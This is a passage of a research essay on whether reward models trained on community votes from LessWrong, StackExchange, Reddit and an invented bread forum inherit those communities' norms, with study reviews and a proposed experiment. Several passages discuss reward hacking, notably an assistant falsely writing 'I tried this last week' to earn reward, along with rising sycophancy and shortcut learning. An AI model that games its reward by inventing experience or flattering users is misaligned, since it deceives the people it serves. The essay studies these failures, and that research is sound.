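Some tests of AI models have the same flaw as the upvotes. One in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) checks for overconfidence on controversial topics by counting hedging words, and marks a response as unhedged if it has none, so Carl would do as well as Ana. Mathematical measures can have a related problem. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) proves that forecasters can improve their expected result on one measure, U-Calibration, by pretending to be less certain than they are. The Brier score doesn't reward this. Someone who believes a claim is 90% likely expects a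 penalty of 0.09 for stating 90% and 0.13 for stating 70%.

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, many authors begin a post with an "epistemic status", a line about how far to trust it. In one example from *Epistemic status an explainer and some thoughts*, the author usefully reports spending about five hours on the original work and three on editing, but other examples are vaguer. *Feature idea epistemic status*, a LessWrong post, criticizes these lines for mostly letting authors show "how witty and subversive they are". If so, the line has become a way to signal membership in the community, and votes for it reward that signal.

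Even sincere voters can't tell from a single post whether its author is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many claims. A member who has read the author for years may know how far to trust their "probably", but the text that the reward model receives doesn't include that reputation. Voters who know the subject can judge a single post better, since they can recognise an unnecessary hedge.

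### Data that would separate the norm from its imitation

To find out whether votes reward good calibration or just hedging, a researcher would need checkable claims, the confidence each author expressed, and votes cast before anyone knew the outcome. The researcher could then compare the votes earned by well-calibrated authors with those earned by authors who just hedge. If hedged claims are right 70% of the time and unhedged ones 80%, the researcher would need about 290 of each to reliably detect the difference.

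An experiment would be quicker. Members could answer baking questions that have known answers and privately record how sure they are. The researcher would then prepare two versions of each answer, one with hedges that match the writer's recorded confidence and one with hedges taken from a different answer. If voters prefer the matching version, they are rewarding hedges that reflect real doubt. If they choose "I think" over a plain statement even when the writer was certain and right, they are rewarding hedging for its own sake.

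No published study of LessWrong or a similar forum seems to combine votes, wording and outcomes. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) comes closest, lacking only outcomes. Na and DeDeo took 5.8 million replies from r/ChangeMyView, where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion, and grouped 1,506 words and phrases into six patterns by which ones tend to occur together. They then applied the patterns to 708,807 replies on LessWrong.

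LessWrong members used the language of probability, such as "more likely" and "quite possible", more than r/ChangeMyView users did, but LessWrong comments dominated by it scored 0.37 points lower than others, against an average of 3.53. Comments dominated by the language of proof and certainty scored 0.17 points lower, and personal or anecdotal ones scored 0.54 points higher. The difference for probability language almost disappeared in discussions of AI (−0.01) and was largest in discussions of physics and the brain (−0.32) and of morality (−0.30).

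This is surprising for a site whose members pride themselves on thinking in probabilities, but it isn't evidence that they dislike good calibration. The pattern includes "almost certainly", which expresses little doubt, and "average person", which has nothing to do with the writer's confidence. Probability words may also no longer distinguish a careful comment from a careless one when everyone uses them.

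Users of r/ChangeMyView can award a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind. Probability language made a delta 15.4% more likely but had almost no effect on upvotes (−0.01), which suggests that deltas might capture some reasoning that upvotes miss. A forum that wants its votes to reflect reasoning could ask members which reply changed their mind. However, personal anecdotes won deltas (+19.7%) as well as upvotes.

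Other evidence on whether karma tracks good thinking is thin. One survey asked LessWrong members ten trivia questions and how confident they were in each answer. High-karma members were slightly less overconfident than others, but a single odd question could account for the overconfidence that remained. Members also didn't earn their karma by answering trivia. *No apparent Dunning Kruger effect for LW participation*, a LessWrong post, reports a correlation of 0.03 between members' karma and their self-reported IQ. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* found a correlation of 0.4 between karma and estimated impact in a sample of eight posts.

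In the discussion of the IQ figures, one commenter suggested asking known experts who had never used the site to rate its contributions again. That would be a good test of whether the votes reflect the quality of the reasoning. It wouldn't show which contributors are calibrated, because the experts would be reading the same hedges as everyone else. Measuring calibration requires going back to check which claims turned out to be true.

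## Whether reward models inherit a community's norms

Even if the bread forum's votes reward sound reasoning, an assistant trained on them may not learn to reason the same way. The reward model may fail to learn the standard from the votes, or the policy model may fail to learn it from the reward model.

### Prediction, inheritance and behaviour

The claim that reward models pick up a community's norms could mean three things. One example of such a norm is that anyone who recommends an unusual baking method should have tried it.

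The claim that a reward model has learned a forum's norms can mean three things. The weakest version is that, given two new replies from the forum, the reward model usually picks the one that members will upvote. Inheritance is a stronger claim, that the reward model also applies the forum's norms to text from outside the forum. A reward model trained on votes from a bread forum that favours tested methods would then score a tested car repair above an untested one. The strongest version is that a policy model trained with this reward model follows the norm itself, for example by telling users when it has no evidence that a method works.

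A reward model can predict a community's votes without inheriting its norms, because it may just recognise popular topics or the regulars' style. Even a reward model that has inherited a norm could produce an assistant that breaks it. For example, if a cooking community favours advice from people who have tried the method, the easiest way for an assistant to earn the reward is to write "I tried this last week", which is false because it can't cook.

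### Predicting votes from typical replies

There is plenty of evidence for prediction, but some of it suggests that predicting votes takes surprisingly little knowledge of what people voted for. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, tried to pick the preferred reply without using any votes. They took seven subreddits from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and converted every reply into an embedding that represents its meaning. To judge a new reply, their method finds the 150 earlier threads most similar to the current one and measures how closely the new reply resembles the replies in them:

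density(x) = (1 / n) × Σ exp(−d(x, xⱼ)² / 2σ²), summed over the n earlier replies

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and σ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. Suppose reply A lies 0.5σ, 1σ and 1σ from three earlier replies, and reply B lies 1σ, 2σ and 2σ from them. A has a density of 0.70 and B has 0.29, so the method picks A.

The table compares this method with a reward model trained on votes.

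| Subreddit | Density picks the preferred reply | Reward model picks it |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/AskHR | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskBaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 57% | 72% |

The earlier replies included both popular and unpopular ones, so density measures how typical a reply is. In r/AskHistorians, typicality predicts votes almost as well as a trained reward model does, perhaps because moderators have already removed most answers that fall short. In r/AskCulinary, typicality misses much more of what determines the votes. The method also tended to do better on pairs with more lopsided votes, where members agreed more strongly.

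Models trained on votes can pick up more particular tastes, such as the liking for sarcasm that Li and colleagues found in r/MaliciousCompliance.

The density method needs little data, which could help a small forum. It reached 95% of its best accuracy with only 150 pairs in r/AskBaking, while r/AskHistorians needed the most, at 1,450. But 95% of an accuracy of 60% is 57%, and guessing gets 50%, so almost a third of the improvement over guessing was still missing. If a few regulars write most of a forum's replies, a "typical" reply will also sound like them. Gerard and Volkova advise against relying on the method in communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, where they think people still need to label the data.

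### Communities with harmful norms

Gerard and Volkova then trained language models for communities that had no preference labels, including eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums. They treated the denser of two replies as the preferred one and trained on these pairs with DPO. AI judges favoured the density-trained model over one trained only to imitate the community's text in 54–58% of comparisons, according to the paper's table. For the Reddit groups, the table gives 54% but the paper's text gives 59%.

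The judges looked for relevance and authenticity, and in some of these groups an authentic reply could be dangerous. Gerard and Volkova warn that a community can accept a post without endorsing it. People who objected may have left, and those who only read don't appear in the data. The method can't detect harmful norms, so any correction has to come from outside it, for example by filtering the data.

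Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, showed how far a language model can reproduce a community's attitudes. They identified six communities in Twitter discussions of dieting and body image from who retweeted whom. For each community, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 of its tweets, along with 52,000 general instructions so that the model could still do other tasks.

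Each copy then answered a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. On a scale of concern about body image, where higher scores mean greater risk, the copy trained on the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0, the one trained on keto dieters scored 33.3, and the one trained on the community that opposes eating disorders scored 13.3.

Answers to a questionnaire look very different from tweets, so the models had learned more than how to write tweets. But Chu and colleagues used no votes and no reward model, so their result shows only that a policy model can pick up attitudes from a community's writing. If a developer fine-tunes a policy model on the bread forum's replies and then trains it with the forum's votes, they may not be able to tell whether the model learned a norm from the replies or from the votes.

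### What a mathematics board's votes teach

Wang and colleagues tested reward models on text unlike their training data. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources, then measured how often each reward model picked the better of two responses on standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of AI-written text. The table also includes a comparison between parts of StackExchange.

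| Source of the votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All of StackExchange | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics board | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 83.3% | 74.9% |
| The other 170 or so StackExchange boards | 85.7% | 72.3% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% |

Votes on mathematics answers were nearly as useful for judging chatbot responses as votes from the whole of StackExchange, and much more useful than votes from Reddit. Some of what a narrow community rewards therefore seems to apply outside it.

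One possible reason is that mathematics answers are easy to check. Votes would then mostly follow correctness, and a reward model that learns to prefer correct answers can apply that preference to any subject. If this were the main reason, boards on less checkable subjects should do worse, but the 170 other boards did slightly better on RewardBench. This isn't a clean test, because those boards include technical subjects too. On RM-Bench, which has sections on mathematics and code, the mathematics and programming boards lead by nearly 3 points. Checkable answers or familiarity with the subject may explain that lead, but not why the other boards beat Reddit by 9 to 12 points.

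Moderation is a better candidate. Wang and colleagues suggest that StackExchange's strict moderation removes replies with little substance, and all its boards share a platform. They also used an existing reward model to discard pairs where its ranking differed from the voters'. This improved the results from Quora's data on every benchmark, but made little difference to the results from StackExchange's data except on questions with objective answers, probably because StackExchange's votes were less noisy. If so, the bread forum's moderators may matter as much as its subject.

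The mathematics board covers a narrow subject but can supply 800,000 pairs, while the invented forum would probably supply a few hundred at most. The amount of data may affect what the model learns, not just how well it learns. Early in training on StackExchange, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when voters preferred the longer reply, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. Nearly all the later improvement came on pairs where voters preferred the shorter reply.

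A reward model thus seems to learn the easy pattern first and the subtler exceptions later. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for every training step, which is more than the forum's entire history contains. A reward model trained only on that history might learn little more than that members like long replies. Starting from a model already trained on a larger set of votes should help.

As the training data grew to 15 million StackExchange pairs, the reward models kept getting better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but no better at predicting the subjective preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style, since some of these judges liked longer answers and the reward model had come to give length less weight. The pattern fits the idea that standards of correctness carry over to new settings more easily than tastes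 do.

Benchmark scores are also a weak test of whether norms carry over. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their social preferences. Models with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). A score of 83.3% is therefore little evidence of which social norms the model learned from the mathematicians' votes. It also doesn't show whether the model learned norms particular to mathematics, such as expecting every step of an argument to appear on the page.

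### Jokes that are funny only on Reddit

The contrast between prediction and transfer is sharper for humour. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) trained models on pairs from three humour datasets, then tested each model on all three, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Tested on | Model trained on Reddit | Model trained on ScaleAI | Model trained on H.Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 72% | 61% |
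| ScaleAI | 52% | 64% | 61% |
| H.Arena | 51% | 66% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit predicted Reddit's preferences better than any other model did but barely predicted preferences elsewhere, probably because it relied on cues that predict votes only on Reddit. Reddit's sense of humour must still be partly shared, because the model trained on ScaleAI's data matched Reddit's preferences 72% of the time. The paper concludes that some preferences in humour are general, such as a liking for clear punchlines, and others are specific to a community.

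But the 52% score doesn't prove that the Reddit model failed to apply Reddit's standards. If Reddit's users and ScaleAI's judges find different things funny, a model could score 52% even if its judgments of ScaleAI's jokes exactly matched a Reddit user's. The mathematics board's reward model matched other people's judgments of chatbot responses, but mathematicians might have preferred different responses, so the match doesn't prove that the model applied the board's standards.

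Comparing a reward model with outsiders' labels mixes two questions: whether the model applies the community's standards, and whether outsiders share them. Testing for inheritance requires the community's own members to judge the same outside text. The audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor had a similar problem, because it found strong preferences in the model's scores for museum art but couldn't trace them to the raters. Suppose a bread forum's reward model agrees with gardeners on 55% of pairs of gardening tips. The model has inherited a good deal from the forum's bakers if they agree with it on 80% of the same pairs, but little if they also agree with it on only 55%.

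### Training a model on Reddit's approval

*KARMA* used Reddit votes to train a reward model, then used that model to train a policy model. The reward model, built on a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, learned from about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts. It was trained to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as much as the comment above it, rather than to compare replies in pairs. It was right about 71% of the time on new comments.

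The reward model then guided the reinforcement learning of six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. One version of each model trained on ordinary chat and another on Reddit conversations, while the original model, without this training, served as a baseline. The ordinary-chat versions received no Reddit text during reinforcement learning, so Reddit's preferences could influence that training only through the reward model.

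TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the scale in the table, scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Original | Trained on ordinary chat | Trained on Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
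| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful when they trained on ordinary chat. *KARMA* concludes that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, since these models were not directly exposed to Reddit's text. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that Reddit's voters favour jokes and answers without caveats.

However, the design has no control for the training procedure, because nobody trained the same models in the same way with a reward model based on another kind of preference. Training a model to score well on any small reward model might make its answers less truthful, whatever the voters liked.

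*KARMA* tries to rule out one version of this problem, that training damaged what the models knew. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, no model trained on ordinary chat lost more than one percentage point. This is useful evidence for the Falcon and LLaMA models but means little for the Pythia models, which started at 20–25%. Each question has four options, so those scores were no better than guessing and had almost no room to fall.

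According to the paper's abstract, factuality fell in every condition, but the paper's table shows that all three Pythia models improved when trained on Reddit text. Two of them ended with almost the same score, about −5.4, although one has 14 times as many parameters as the other. They may have become more truthful, or training may instead have reduced both to similar, uninformative answers.

Toxicity also depended on the training text. It fell in five of the six models trained on ordinary chat, but among those trained on Reddit text it rose in three and fell in three. The reward model was the same in both cases, so knowing what a reward model has learned isn't enough to predict how the policy model will behave.

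A reward model that predicts a community's votes better can still make the model it trains behave worse. In a further experiment, *KARMA* gave the reward model the subreddit's name and the time of posting, and its AUC for predicting votes rose from 0.750 to 0.772. But Falcon 1B was more toxic when trained with this reward model than with the simpler one (0.100 compared with 0.041), and more sycophantic (0.593 compared with 0.383). Results for Pythia 1B were mixed.

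*KARMA* attributes this to shortcut learning. A comment posted at the right hour in a busy subreddit tends to get votes whatever its content, so a model given the hour and the subreddit can predict votes while learning less from the text. The finding is tentative because it rests on only two small models. Still, a developer who chooses between reward models only by how well they predict the forum's votes could choose the worse one.

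The damage may also be limited to small models or to Reddit. Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model first on StackExchange votes and then on their company's own preference data, and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter policy model. That policy model scored higher on all eight benchmarks than one whose reward model was trained without the votes. Its creative writing score, for example, was 78.1, compared with 73.5. Forum votes can evidently help a capable assistant. The result doesn't show whether the assistant behaves like a StackExchange user, because the benchmarks didn't measure that and the reward model was trained on the company's data last.

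Neither project provides much evidence about tight-knit communities. *KARMA*'s comments came from 14,000 subreddits, an average of about 29 each, so its reward model could learn what Reddit's users have in common but hardly anything about a particular group. The best evidence that one community's preferences can reach a policy model is still the modest effect that Kumar and colleagues found when they trained with subreddit names.

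### Values from the base model

A reward model may also have values that did not come from the community's votes. Developers build it from a language model, called the base model, that has already picked up many attitudes from its training text. If the bread forum's reward model favors modest, well-sourced answers, the base model may have favored them already.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their earlier work included two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the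 one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten reward models ranked words.

Across 54 prompts, the Llama group favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and the Gemma group favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The language models they were built from showed the same difference. The team trained reward models on both bases, using identical settings and varying the source and amount of preference data, and found the difference "surprisingly durable". One of the datasets had about 77,000 pairs, so the bread forum's few hundred would be even less likely to remove the difference.

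The base model has a second chance to influence the result, because the policy model starts from one too. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the model that reinforcement learning aims at:

P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × exp(β × r)

Here r is the reply's reward, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose β is 1 and a joke about Martin adds 0.41 to a reply's reward. A policy model that would have joked 50% of the time will now joke 60% of the time, while one that would have joked 20% of the time will increase only to 27%. Two developers could therefore use the same forum's reward model and end up with assistants that behave quite differently if they start with different policy models.

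*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) provides further evidence that reward models share values from some common source. The study compared the opinions that seven open reward models favoured with different demographic groups' answers to American public opinion surveys. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The cause may be base models trained on similar text or similarities in the preference data, and the study can't separate the two. Elle also found that telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect, so a developer probably can't get a community's norms just by naming the community in the prompt.

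The training data matters as well as the base model. Wang and colleagues used the same base model for every source of votes, so the gap of more than 7 points between StackExchange and Reddit must come from the data. Gerard and Volkova repeated their training with four other base models from Gemma and Llama, the two families that differed on love and freedom, and accuracy at matching Reddit's votes changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

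These results are compatible if votes determine a reward model's preferences on the kinds of question people voted on, and the base model determines the rest. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma might both learn that the bread forum prefers grams. If the votes never covered how to respond to a beginner whose loaf has failed, the models might still disagree about whether to comfort her or urge her to try again. How well a reward model predicts votes would then depend little on its base model, while whether it inherits the community's norms would depend on it heavily, so success at one would not be good evidence of success at the other.

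A shared base model could also explain part of the mathematics board's success. Perhaps the model could already tell good answers from bad in a general way, and training on votes from almost any well-moderated board was enough to strengthen that ability. The results from smaller models support this a little, since votes can't teach a model to prefer correct answers if it can't recognise them. When Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same StackExchange votes, it didn't improve on any of the benchmarks with objective answers, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.

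### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained one reward model on a small community's judgements and another on a matched broad sample, then compared them on outside text. The nearest comparison is in *VASTU*, where Goyal and colleagues found that models trained on a single subreddit predicted votes slightly better than models trained on all 15 together. The gap was widest for the simplest type of model, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.65. The single-subreddit models had about a fifteenth of the data, which is a good sign for small communities. But this comparison tests only vote prediction, and the subreddits are large.

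The bread forum could provide a better test. Its 120 members would each privately judge 50 pairs of replies about baking, from a set of 1,000, so that every pair gets six votes. A broad sample of 120 home bakers would judge the same pairs, with the same number of votes per person. Apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of labels would then come from the people. Private voting would also remove most of the returned favours and herding, so a developer who cares about those should train another reward model on the forum's ordinary votes.

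The researchers would train two reward models on each group's labels, one from a Llama base and one from a Gemma base. Both groups would then judge 1,000 pairs of replies on other subjects, such as gardening and car repair, and all four models would score the same pairs. The informative pairs are those on which the groups clearly disagree. The table gives invented results for two extreme cases. Each figure is the share of these disputed pairs on which a reward model gives the higher score to the reply the forum's members prefer.

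| Reward model | If the voters determine its norms | If the base model does |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's labels, Llama base | 65% | 58% |
| Forum's labels, Gemma base | 65% | 42% |
| Home bakers' labels, Llama base | 45% | 58% |
| Home bakers' labels, Gemma base | 45% | 42% |

With 200 disputed pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a difference of 20 points would be easy to detect. The reward model would probably inherit some norms and not others. To let the researchers see which ones carried over, some of the pairs should differ in only one respect, such as whether the writer cites a source, claims to have tried the method, or hedges.

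To test behaviour, the researchers would use each reward model to train a copy of the same policy model on the same prompts. They would also train a copy with a reward model built from randomly shuffled labels, the control that *KARMA* lacked. Members and outsiders would then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers should check separately whether the assistants' hedges match how often they are right, and whether any of them has begun to claim baking experience it doesn't have.

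The main risk is that 1,000 pairs are too few, which could make a forum with strong norms look as if it had passed on none. Starting all the reward models from general-purpose ones would help, as long as both groups' models have the same general-purpose training. The researchers could also repeat the training with 250 and 500 pairs. If the gap between the forum's models and the home bakers' models keeps growing with more data, votes beyond the first 1,000 would probably widen it further. If the gap stays near zero at all three sizes while the models get better at predicting each group's votes on baking, the forum's norms probably have little effect on the models' scores for topics other than bread.
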